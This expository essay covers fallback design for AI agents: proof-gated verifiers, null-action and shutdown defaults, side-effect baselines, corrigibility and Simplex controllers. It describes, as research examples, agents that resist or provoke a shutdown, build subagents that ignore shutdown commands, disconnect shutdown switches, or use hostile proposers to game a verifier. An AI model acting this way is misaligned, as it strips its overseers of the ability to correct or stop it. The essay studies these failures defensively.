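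Another idea is to make the agent uncertain about its own actions, for example because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that if the agent is 95% sure that it faces the original problem, it can still reason spuriously within that 95%. Uncertainty can also create new bad reasons. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would then be malfunctioning, so it always goes left without learning anything about the path on the right.

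Epsilon-exploration makes the agent take every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it can learn what each action does. But the results can be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code and may overlook a rare, unpredictable theft. Exploration would then make stealing look profitable, although an agent that stole as a matter of policy wouldn't get the job.

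Exploration also conflicts with the purpose of a proof gate, since the agent has to take actions the verifier hasn't approved. If the register agent wrote wrong numbers in 1% of its decisions, it would lose $10 per decision on average, half the prize for a right answer.

Fallenstein points to two solutions by Slepnev, one called "playing chicken". If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. A sound theory can then never prove that the agent won't take the $10, because the agent would take it and make the theorem false. This blocks the spurious proof, which relied on showing that the agent leaves the $10 behind. If the theory is sound, the rule also never forces a bad action.

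The difficulty is in the search, because an agent with limited time may miss a long proof about its own behaviour, and a proposer could use what it missed. Slepnev has a version for an agent with a halting oracle, which can determine whether any program will ever stop, but no computer can do that. In a proof-gated agent, the trusted part would have to search for these predictions, and designers wanted to leave searching to the proposer.

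### An agent that receives EU as a function

The suggester-verifier design avoids the original five-and-ten problem because its target theorem doesn't contain sentences about what the agent will do. EU is a function with a value for every action, whether or not the agent takes it. In this problem, EU(o, $5) = 5 and EU(o, $10) = 10. To get the agent to take the $5, the proposer would have to prove

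EU(o, $5) ≥ EU(o, $10),

which is 5 ≥ 10. Suppose for the sake of argument that this had a proof. The agent would take the $5, but the inequality would still be false, since taking the $5 doesn't change the value of the function at $10. Step 5 of the spurious argument fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

Soares's expression do(A := a) gives the same protection by setting the action from outside. Schmidhuber's target theorem also gives it, by comparing the states that result from replacing the switchbit's true value with 1 and with 0.

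The protection depends on how designers define EU. If they define EU(o, a) as the average utility given that this particular agent takes a, the problem returns. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that event a probability of zero, and the formula then divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant observe that describing a world with a gap where any agent could go is "most of the work". The suggester-verifier design assumes that the designers already have such a description.

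It is harder when the world responds to the agent's program as well as to its actions. In the button example, the value of waiting depends on the agent's own policy, and the proposer's argument about that policy misled the agent. The same problem arises in the job interview, where an EU function that holds the interviewer's opinion fixed gives stealing a high value, since a guard who already has the job gains by it. The proposer can then prove that stealing is at least as good as a default of guarding the goods, and the verifier will accept the proof. But an interviewer who reads the code will see that the agent would steal, and won't hire it.

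## Why doing nothing can be unsafe

Fallenstein and Soares consider the "do nothing" fallback unlikely to destroy the world, and the case for it is good. An agent that sends no commands can't carry out a harmful plan, however clever its proposer is, and inaction suits many machines. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a cleaning robot. If it stops in the middle of a room, the room stays dirty and probably nothing worse happens.

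But "unlikely to destroy the world" is a low standard, and a fallback that regularly causes car crashes can still meet it. The cleaning robot can safely stop because a dirty floor isn't urgent and the robot doesn't fall over when its motors stop.

### What "nothing" can mean

Designers who choose a null action still have to decide what the machine does. The agent could send no signal to the motors, repeat its last command, hold its position, or leave a request unanswered. For a cleaning robot that is already standing still, these probably all have the same effect.

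Doing nothing can be unsafe when an agent controls a drone. Suppose the drone is 20 metres above the ground and flying at 3 metres per second towards a wall 12 metres away. The agent sends commands to the drone's flight controller, a simpler program that sets the speed of the rotors. The agent now has no verified proposal.

| Meaning of "nothing" | Result |
|---|---|
| No signal to the motors | The rotors stop, and the drone hits the ground after about 2 seconds at roughly 20 metres per second |
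| Repeat the last command | The drone hits the wall after 4 seconds |
| Hold position | The drone stops and hovers until its battery runs out |
| Don't reply | The result depends on what the flight controller does when commands stop arriving |

Holding position is the only option in the table that is clearly safe for a while, but it still takes action because the rotors have to keep correcting for gusts of wind. Someone therefore has to verify the sensors and the correction program. If the agent doesn't reply, whoever wrote the flight controller has in effect chosen the fallback.

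In the register puzzle, the parent showed that inaction leads to ∅ by checking that the child's hardware does nothing without a command. The same property makes inaction unsafe for a flying drone, because the drone falls if its motors receive no commands.

Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that a null action exists. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume a "noop" action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. Their test worlds are small grids in which an agent that does nothing stays on its square. They also mention Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's definition, in which inaction means that nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues point out that this definition is slightly different, because an idle agent can affect its surroundings just by being there.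 For example, an idle drone may be 20 metres in the air, but it would still be in its box if nobody had launched it.

### The world moves on

Doing nothing is dangerous when the situation will get worse unless the agent acts. Lindner and colleagues observe that if an agent driving on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Returning to the state the car was in when the agent took control may not be safe either, since a human driver may have handed it over while it was moving. Lindner and colleagues consider designing safe defaults for tasks that need continuous control an open problem. Experts can sometimes write a policy they know to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always possible.

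Designers therefore need to know how long the agent can keep taking the null action. A drone with ten minutes of battery left can hover for a few seconds while its proposer searches for a proof, but a car on a bend may not be able to wait that long safely.

Suppose a car is approaching a bend, but the definition of EU leaves out the car's motion, as if it were parked. The definition gives inaction a value of 0.95, when its true value is 0.05. A proposal to steer round the bend is worth 0.90, so the verifier correctly applies the comparison criterion and rejects it, and the agent does nothing and crashes.

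### A plan that stops halfway

An agent can also create the danger itself by leaving a task unfinished. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go from a house to a shop. It opens the front door and steps outside. If it then does nothing, the door stays open and the wind knocks over a vase in the house. The agent has to close the door to prevent this.

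Suppose the outcomes have these utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| The agent stays at home with the door closed | 0.50 |
| It opens the door, closes it behind itself and goes to the shop | 0.90 |
| It opens the door, leaves it open and goes to the shop | 0.35 |
| It opens the door and then does nothing | 0.20 |

The value of a default action depends on the state the agent has put itself in. Suppose the verifier approves opening the door. Once the agent is outside, the proposer fails to find a proof about closing the door, so the agent takes its null action and the vase breaks. The agent ends up with 0.20, when it could have had 0.50 by never opening the door. The same null action would have been harmless before the agent opened it.

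Whether the verifier should have approved the first step depends on how likely the second proof was. Let q be the probability that the proposer delivers a valid proof for closing the door and going to the shop, and suppose the agent otherwise does nothing. Opening the door is then worth

0.90q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.70q.

Opening the door is worth at least 0.50 only if q is at least 3/7, or about 43%. If q is 80%, it is worth 0.76 and is a reasonable gamble, although one time in five the agent will end up worse off than if it had stayed at home. If q is 30%, opening the door is worth only 0.41.

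To define EU correctly, designers must specify how often the proposer will succeed, but they use a proposer precisely because they can't predict what it will find. If they instead assumed that the agent always finishes what it starts, opening the door would be valued at 0.90, and the verifier would approve it even with q at 30%.

The half-finished plan also lowers the standard for the next proposal. At home, a proposal had to be worth at least 0.50, but outside with the door open it only has to be worth 0.20. The verifier will therefore approve going to the shop and leaving the door open, which is worth 0.35. It would have rejected that whole trip at the start. A hostile proposer could get the trip approved in two pieces if the definition of EU overvalues the first piece.

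### Protecting the agent between steps

Counting only the default after the first step avoids the need to predict the proposer. Soares's fallback condition does this for successors, and designers can apply it to the agent's own next decision. Opening the door leads to a state where the default is worth 0.20, which is less than 0.50, so the agent stays at home.

This is safe but very restrictive. The agent would stay at home even if q were 99%, when opening the door is worth about 0.89. Lindner and colleagues object similarly to methods that judge an action by assuming the agent does nothing afterwards. Such a method may treat a jump as dangerous because it assumes the agent never prepares to land.

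Alternatively, the proposer could submit both steps as one proposal, so that the agent doesn't open the door until it has a proof about the whole plan. This works if the proof covers what may happen between the steps. If the proof assumes that the door will close and the door jams, the agent may be outside with a proof that no longer applies.

Designers can also change the fallback policy, so that it closes the door whenever the agent finds it open. Suppose this leaves the agent outside with the vase intact, which is also worth 0.50. Opening the door is now worth

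0.90q + 0.50(1 − q) = 0.50 + 0.40q,

which is never less than 0.50. The agent can start the plan without anyone estimating q. In return, the designers have to verify in advance that the agent can close the door, and they need a similar rule for every other state in which an approved action might leave the agent.

### When other people rely on the agent

Doing nothing can also be worse than never having deployed the agent. Suppose a gardener opens the vents of a greenhouse on hot mornings. The owners install an agent to do this, and the gardener stops coming. One morning the agent has no proof, so it leaves the vents closed and the plants overheat. If the owners had never installed the agent, the gardener would have opened the vents.

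The highway example also involves reliance, since a driver who has handed over control may no longer be watching the road. Designers can easily miss reliance because it develops after they have examined the null action. For example, the gardener may have taken another job even though the greenhouse and the agent's code haven't changed since the first day.

Silence can mislead people too. If colleagues treat an unanswered request as permission, an agent approves the request by not replying, even if its designers counted not replying as doing nothing.

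### Inaction as a baseline for side effects

Research on side effects, mostly between 2018 and 2021, had to define inaction more carefully. It concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward that designers specify. A reward for carrying a box across a room may not mention the vase in the way, so the agent has no reason to avoid breaking it. Researchers tried to discourage such damage without listing every object that matters. They subtracted a penalty for changing the world:

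reward for the task − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state).

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline state is usually the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The agent can still act, but the penalty compares its actions with inaction, just as the comparison criterion compares them with a null default.

Krakovna and colleagues measure the distance by relative reachability, which is about how many situations the agent can still bring about. Let R(s; x) be 1 if the agent is already in state x, 0 if it can't get there from s, and γⁿ if it needs n steps, where γ is slightly below 1. With s as the actual state and s′ as the baseline state, the distance is the average over all states x of

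max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

If γ is 0.99 and a state is ten steps from the baseline, its reachability from the baseline is about 0.90. An action that makes the state unreachable lowers its reachability to 0. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. The designers supply some extra reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could get under the i-th function if it took action a in state s and acted as well as possible afterwards. The penalty is

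Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop)|,

scaled to the agent's situation. If an action changes two such values from 10 and 6 to 4 and 7, the unscaled penalty is 6 + 1 = 7. Gains count as well as losses, partly because an agent that escaped being switched off would gain ability under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues report that as few as five random functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their tests.

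### Three baselines and how they fail

The research compared three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

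Krakovna and colleagues tested these with simple learning agents in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. Taking the sushi off the belt doesn't affect how quickly it can get there. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so a starting-state baseline penalises the agent for it even though the person caused it. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi away. These agents scored 0 on a scale from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, the agents did almost perfectly, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

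Another test rewards the agent for taking a vase off the belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The inaction baseline assumes the agent did nothing, in which case the vase would have broken, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact. Many agents with this baseline took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back so that it broke. Some versions of relative reachability avoided this because they did not penalise reversible changes. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline passed the test because it penalised the agent only once for moving the vase.

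Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their own gridworlds. An agent with the starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and one with the inaction baseline rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. Their full method, with a stepwise baseline and a perfect model of the environment, passed all five tests.

| Baseline | Harmless change under way | Vase the agent has just saved |
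|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent interferes | Agent leaves it safe |
| Inaction from the start | Agent leaves it alone | Agent often puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves it alone | Agent leaves it safe |

These results came from toy worlds with a few objects, an obvious null action, and often a perfect simulation of what that action would do. They are good evidence that a badly chosen baseline can produce perverse behaviour, but weaker evidence that the stepwise baseline is safe elsewhere.

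### Why the stepwise baseline isn't enough

Krakovna and colleagues introduced the house with the open door in 2020 as a counterexample to the stepwise baseline. The agent predicts that if it opens the door and then does nothing, the vase will break, so it receives a penalty for opening the door. It opens the door anyway and goes outside. Doing nothing from there also leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and the agent has no incentive to save the vase.

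The comparison criterion has this weakness too, which is why the standard fell from 0.50 to 0.20 when the agent stepped outside.

Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing from the start and the vase is still intact. In the same paper, they tested a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. When the reward covered only tasks that would still have been possible under that baseline, the agent never did. A version that used a neural network to approximate the reward interfered about 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

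Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start also brings back the problem of an agent that saves a vase and then lets it break. Krakovna and colleagues proposed to prevent this by rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes its work. Lindner and colleagues objected that some tasks have no clear finished state and that a large continuing reward could outweigh other damage. The agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that the problem remained unsolved.

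Krakovna and colleagues say that their baseline represents what happens by default and needn't be safe. If the default turns out badly, the agent didn't cause the outcome, so it isn't a side effect. That is reasonable for deciding what to blame on an agent, but it doesn't help a designer who borrows the definition to choose a fallback policy, because the agent will carry out the fallback.

A disastrous default causes trouble even when it is only used as a standard of comparison. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A stepwise baseline gives the agent no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but note that this is hard to define in a way that works for every task.

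### Recent uses of the baseline

Researchers still use these baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise version and penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends attainable utility preservation to scores from several overseers. Its cautious baseline action may be "do nothing".

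In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) judge an agent's performance against a "baseline value", which is the expected value, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below this baseline counts as detrimental. They model the world without the agent as changing by its own rules, so people carry on with whatever they would have done.

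This makes a difference in the greenhouse. Suppose a morning on which the gardener opens the vents is worth 0.70. The agent controls the vents more precisely, so a morning on which it has a proof is worth 0.90. If it has no proof and does nothing, the morning is worth 0.10. Let q now be the chance that it has a proof. With the agent installed, an average morning is worth

0.90q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.80q.

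The agent meets the comparison criterion every morning because its default is worth only 0.10. But it matches or beats the gardener only if q is at least 75%. At 70%, an average morning is worth 0.66, so installing the agent made things worse even though every proof was correct.

A robot that knocks over a vase also causes an outcome below the baseline value, but few people would call that a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a much lower reference point, called orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the block-building computer game *Minecraft*, such a course of events might replace a carefully built city with randomly chosen blocks. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value.

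If the orthogonal value of a greenhouse morning is 0.05, an agent with q at 70% has fallen about 6% of the way, while an agent that never finds a proof, and so does nothing every morning, has fallen about 92%. The owners could prevent most of that loss without changing the agent by paying the gardener to check the vents on hot mornings.

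## Shutdown as the fallback

The greenhouse agent can look for a proof again the next morning, but an agent whose default action is shutdown gives up that chance. Shutdown suits designers who would rather lose the agent's work than let a possibly faulty agent continue.

### Three ways to stop

Cutting the power is the fastest way to stop a machine and relies on the least software. An orderly shutdown takes several steps, such as finishing a movement, lowering a load and then switching off. A restart stops the computer only briefly, reloads its software and hands control back.

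Each kind of shutdown needs a safe resting state, a path to it, and equipment that keeps the system there. For a restart, the system only has to stay safe until the computer is running again.

| System | Resting state | Path to it | What keeps it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | Standing still | Cut power to the motors | Friction |
| Car on a busy road | Parked away from traffic | Several seconds of braking and steering | Parking brake |
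| Nuclear reactor | No chain reaction and cool fuel | Insert the control rods, then remove heat | Water, pumps and power for the pumps |

Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first around 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out most of the emergency power. Cooling failed and all three cores melted, even though the shutdown had worked.

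For driverless cars, the standard fallback is to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. Reaching that stop can be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise later recalled its cars to change the software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this.

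A car can also make the wrong choice by stopping where it is. Waymo driverless cars stopped in the road during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. One car waiting at a dead traffic light is a nuisance, but many can block a street that an ambulance needs. Cars with the same fallback policy are likely to use it at the same time, because one event can affect them all.

An orderly shutdown needs more verification than a single default action. A self-driving car has to make many steering and braking decisions to pull over, and it can't wait for its proposer to justify each one, because the lack of a proven proposal is why it is pulling over. Designers therefore have to verify the whole sequence in advance, including when the car should not pull over.

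### Staying safe while the computer restarts

*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) shows how a machine can stay safe while its only computer restarts. In each control cycle, an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, suggests a command. A trusted module calculates where the command could lead. If the command fails this check, a simpler verified controller supplies another. This design resembles a proof-gated agent, except that the trusted module does the calculation itself instead of checking a proof.

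A hardware timer called a watchdog restarts the computer unless the software resets the timer every cycle. The software resets it only if the trusted module has finished its work for that cycle. If the operating system freezes, the timer runs out and the computer reloads everything from read-only storage.

Nothing controls the motors during the restart, so they continue to follow the last command. That command must therefore be safe for longer than one cycle. In the tests by Jagtap and colleagues, a cycle lasted 50 milliseconds and a restart took at most 250. The trusted module accepted a command only if it met three conditions:

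1. After 50 milliseconds, the machine is in the verified controller's recoverable set. If nothing has gone wrong, that controller can then choose the next command.
2. If the same command continues for 300 milliseconds, the machine is again in the recoverable set. The verified controller can then take over after a restart.
3. The machine stays within its safety limits for the whole 300 milliseconds.

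Suppose a robot is moving at 3 metres per second towards a wall and needs 1.5 metres to brake. The untrusted controller proposes keeping this speed. If the computer then fails, the robot travels another 0.9 metres before the verified controller can brake, so the module can accept the command only if the wall is at least 2.4 metres away. If a restart took 10 seconds, the wall would have to be nearly 32 metres away, and the robot could never move at that speed in a 20-metre room.

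As this example suggests, a slower restart leaves fewer states from which the machine is safe. Jagtap and colleagues note that there may be none, in which case designers have to relax the safety limits or find a computer that restarts faster. They changed their own computer's start-up program to cut the restart time from seconds to under 250 milliseconds.

Jagtap and colleagues tested the design on a simulated pendulum and a laboratory model of a helicopter. They made the untrusted controller send the maximum voltage in the wrong direction, froze the operating system and let a faulty task hold a resource that the trusted software needed. Both machines stayed safe each time. These tests are useful, but the researchers chose the faults themselves, and the guarantee depends on some demanding assumptions. The hardware must be reliable, and a fault may stop the trusted software from producing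 output but must not change that output. The computer must also run long enough after each restart for the verified controller to send at least one command.

### Lost work and timed restarts

A restart can cause trouble even if it takes no time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) studies computers that run several control tasks, each with a deadline. After a restart, the computer has to repeat every task it had started but not finished.

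In one of their examples, three tasks take 1, 2 and 4 units of time and repeat every 3, 8 and 22 units. The computer can normally complete them all on time. If it restarts just before time 10, when all three tasks are unfinished, it has to begin each of them again. The longest then misses its deadline at time 22, even if the restart itself takes no time. Letting a nearly finished task finish without interruption can prevent this, because a restart then wastes less work.

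These restarts respond to a fault, but software that an attacker has taken over may not produce an obvious one. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) describes how a system that restarts only after a crash can stay corrupted until it crashes. The alternative is to restart on a timer, whether or not anything seems wrong.

In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) work out how often such restarts must happen. Physical systems take time to become dangerous, even if an attacker has full control. After each restart, the computer keeps its network connections off and calculates how long it could run under an attacker's control and still be recoverable after another restart. It sends this time to a separate hardware timer and only then reconnects. If the machine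 is already too close to danger, a safety controller moves it away first.

| | Laboratory helicopter | Warehouse heating and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Time to restart | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Average share of time the main controller runs | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The warehouse loses almost nothing from restarting, because its temperature takes well over an hour to leave the permitted range in the best case. The helicopter spends about a third of its time restarting or under its safety controller, and it may not have time to set up an internet connection between restarts.

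Restarting a proof-gated agent makes sense if a software fault stopped the proposer from finding a proof. A restart also removes any changes the agent has made to its own software, whether harmful or useful. But if the statement has no proof, the proposer will fail again after each restart, and the agent may restart forever. Designers could have the agent switch to another fallback after a set number of restarts.

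### Agents that stop unless told to continue

An agent could also shut down by default and keep running only while it receives permission. Sterritt and Hinchey (2004), in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, propose this design for software agents and spacecraft. They model it on apoptosis, a process in which a cell destroys itself unless it keeps receiving chemical signals to stay alive.

Many systems use a "heartbeat", a regular message from a component to show that it is still working. The stay-alive signal goes the other way, from a supervisor to the agent, and shows that the agent still has permission to operate.

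Their main example is ANTS, a NASA concept for sending a thousand tiny spacecraft to the asteroid belt. Some would be workers with scientific instruments, and others would be "rulers" that direct them. If a worker suffered damage or disrupted the swarm, and couldn't repair itself, a ruler would stop sending it the signal. Mission control could hardly supervise each spacecraft directly, because a message to deep space and its reply can take more than 40 minutes.

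The scheme could also stop agents that outlive their purpose. Sterritt and Hinchey retell a story about a retired server. Years later, a new computer was given the same name, and it received email that had been waiting on other machines, some of it three years old. A software agent that arrived so late might install an obsolete update and bring down a network. If the agent had needed a regular signal to keep running, it would probably have stopped long before.

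Sterritt and Hinchey offer this as a concept and didn't test it. An agent can't easily tell a withdrawn signal from a lost one. Suppose a supervisor sends a signal every hour and each has an independent 1% chance of getting lost. An agent that stops at the first missing signal will run for about 100 hours on average. Waiting for three missing signals in a row raises that average to about a million hours, but the agent may then take up to three hours to stop after the supervisor withdraws permission.

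The agent can't choose when the signal will disappear, so it has to be able to shut down safely from every state it enters. The supervisor also has to be trustworthy. In ANTS, the rulers are themselves agents that depend on a signal, and a faulty ruler could shut down healthy workers.

### What Soares and colleagues require of a shutdown

Such schemes assume that the agent will obey. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask what would make an agent that maximises expected utility do so. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button, and they list five conditions for its utility function:

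1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button or cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A simple design gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses a shutdown button. If the reward is too low, the agent may try to keep people away from the button. If the reward is too high, it may try to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving so badly that its frightened programmers press it.

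Armstrong's utility indifference technique is meant to remove both incentives. Soares and colleagues analyse a version that adds a correction to the value of shutting down, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. The correction is the expected normal value of the agent's earlier action minus its expected value in a shutdown.

This meets the first condition but fails the fourth. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could write a version that halts the machines on command or a slightly more efficient version that ignores the command.

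| Software | Normal value | Shutdown value | Correction | Corrected shutdown value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on command | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Ignores the command | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the command. The penalty of 1,000 makes no difference, because the correction fully compensates the agent for it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't accept any loss of normal value, however small, to keep its subagents under control.

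The same correction can make the agent cause its own shutdown. In another of their examples, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent can also build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the normal value is 10. The correction makes a shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm, as if pressing the button after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails.

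Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with subagents, but leads the agent to act as if it had false beliefs and to take bad gambles. Later researchers noted that indifferent agents also have no reason to maintain equipment they need only during a shutdown. A revised method, causal indifference, is meant to produce agents that prepare for a shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether one is given.

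It remains unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping its subagents controllable. Making this an absolute priority would be a poor choice, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Letting the verifier carry out the shutdown

If no proposal passes, a proof-gated agent's verifier runs the shutdown program, whether or not this serves the agent's goal. Designers therefore don't need to find a reward that makes the agent indifferent to shutdown, and the proposer can't use arguments to stop a shutdown that has already begun.

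The agent's goal still affects which proposals the verifier accepts. Under the comparison criterion, a proposal has to be at least as good as shutting down. Suppose shutdown has an EU of 0.20 because the agent's work would stop, while continuing to work and disconnecting the shutdown switch has an EU of 0.60. The verifier accepts the second option as a proposal. The proof is valid, but carrying out the proposal removes the agent's fallback for later decisions.

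Designers could raise the value of shutdown to 0.95, but most useful proposals would then fail and the agent would rarely do any work. It is better to add a separate requirement that every accepted action leaves the shutdown mechanism working, or to put the mechanism out of the agent's reach. The design by Abdi and colleagues takes the second approach, with a timer that accepts one setting after each restart, while the network is still off, and ignores later attempts to change it.

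An untrusted proposer can also cause a shutdown whenever it likes by submitting nothing. A hostile one could wait until the agent was carrying a heavy load over a crowd. The verifier can prevent a dangerous shutdown only by rejecting the earlier steps that would lead to such a state, or by using a shutdown sequence that puts the load down safely.

### Subagents that are already running

The verifier controls the commands that pass through it. It doesn't control programs that the agent has already started on other computers, or machines that run on their own software. Such programs may keep running after the agent shuts down, and they may be less safe without its supervision.

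The target theorem must therefore include the fourth condition of Soares and colleagues. Before the agent starts a subagent, the proposer should have to prove that the subagent will obey shutdown commands and will start only subagents that do the same. Reading the code may be enough to prove this for a simple program. If the subagent acts on its own proofs, the Löbian obstacle may return when the argument relies on those proofs being sound. Designers can avoid this by building the shutdown mechanism into the subagent's hardware or a fixed part of its code.

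A stay-alive signal could reach subagents even after their parent has stopped working, but how long they keep running without permission depends on who produces it. Suppose the operators send an hourly signal and every agent stops after three hours without one. If the parent makes its own signals for its subagents, they won't miss any until it stops, so they may run for six hours after the operators withdraw permission, and their own subagents may run for nine. If each agent can only forward the operators' signals, they all stop after about three hours.

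However, stopping everything at once isn't always safe. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown command while constructing a building. If it immediately stops controlling the heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days, and it might interpret that duty in a harmful way.

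Designers need to decide in advance which subagents should stop at once, which should finish a step first and which should keep running. A program that orders building materials can stop immediately, while one that controls a crane should lower the load first. In a reactor, the program that runs the cooling pumps has to keep running long after the others have stopped.

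## A verified conservative controller as the fallback

A program that lowers a crane's load before switching off is already a small controller, because it has to respond to the load's height and swing. Designers can also install a fallback controller that runs the whole machine for as long as necessary, so an agent with no verified proposal doesn't have to stop. This controller may be slow or clumsy, but engineers understand it.

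Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it, and it has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a person.
- The baseline controller does the job less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe.
- The decision module, which engineers have also verified, chooses which of the two controls the machine.

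These correspond to the proposer, the fallback policy and the verifier. The restart design of Jagtap and colleagues has the same three parts.

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) reports that engineers have used the design in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. Early versions ran all three parts as software on one computer, so the guarantee also depended on the operating system. Later versions put the baseline controller and decision module on a separate chip. Mohan and colleagues used that separation to defend against malware such as Stuxnet, which damaged industrial motors by changing their speeds. Their chip also times the advanced controller's program to detect added code, which takes extra time to run, and can switch to the baseline controller before the machine does anything unusual.

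### Admissible and recoverable states

A state is everything the engineers' model tracks about the machine and its surroundings, such as position and speed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety constraint, such as a car not touching anything. The recoverable set is a set of admissible states that the machine never leaves if it starts in one of them and the baseline controller is in control.

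Some admissible states aren't recoverable because machines have momentum. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but nothing can stop it in time.

The recoverable set also depends on what the baseline controller can do. Suppose a car is 35 metres from a stopped lorry and needs 40 metres to brake, but the next lane is empty. The baseline controller could avoid a collision only if it can change lanes. A less capable baseline controller therefore keeps the advanced controller out of states that a more capable one could recover from.

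### The acceptance rule and its proof

Let x be the current state, u a proposed command and F(x, u) the state one time step later. R is the recoverable set, and π_fb(x) is the baseline controller's command in state x. The decision module accepts u if F(x, u) is in R. Otherwise it sends π_fb(x).

Engineers have to prove two facts in advance:

1. Every state in R is admissible.
2. If x is in R, then F(x, π_fb(x)) is also in R.

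The rest is a proof by induction. The system starts in R. Suppose it is still in R after n steps. If the decision module accepts the next command, the next state is in R, because that is what the module checked. If the module rejects the command, the next state is in R by fact 2. The system is therefore in R after n + 1 steps, and so after any number of steps. By fact 1, it is always in an admissible state. (If the machine could break a constraint and recover between two decisions, engineers have to rule that out separately.)

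Like the argument by cases for the suggester-verifier design, this argument does not depend on the untrusted component. But it covers the machine's whole future rather than a single decision, because every accepted command leads to a state where the fallback still works.

Engineers can also change the advanced controller without repeating the safety verification, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. A Simplex system can therefore accept any new advanced controller without a proof, whereas a tiling agent struggles to approve a new version of itself. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise because the decision module and baseline controller stay the same. If the system could rewrite those too, it would need a proof about the replacements.

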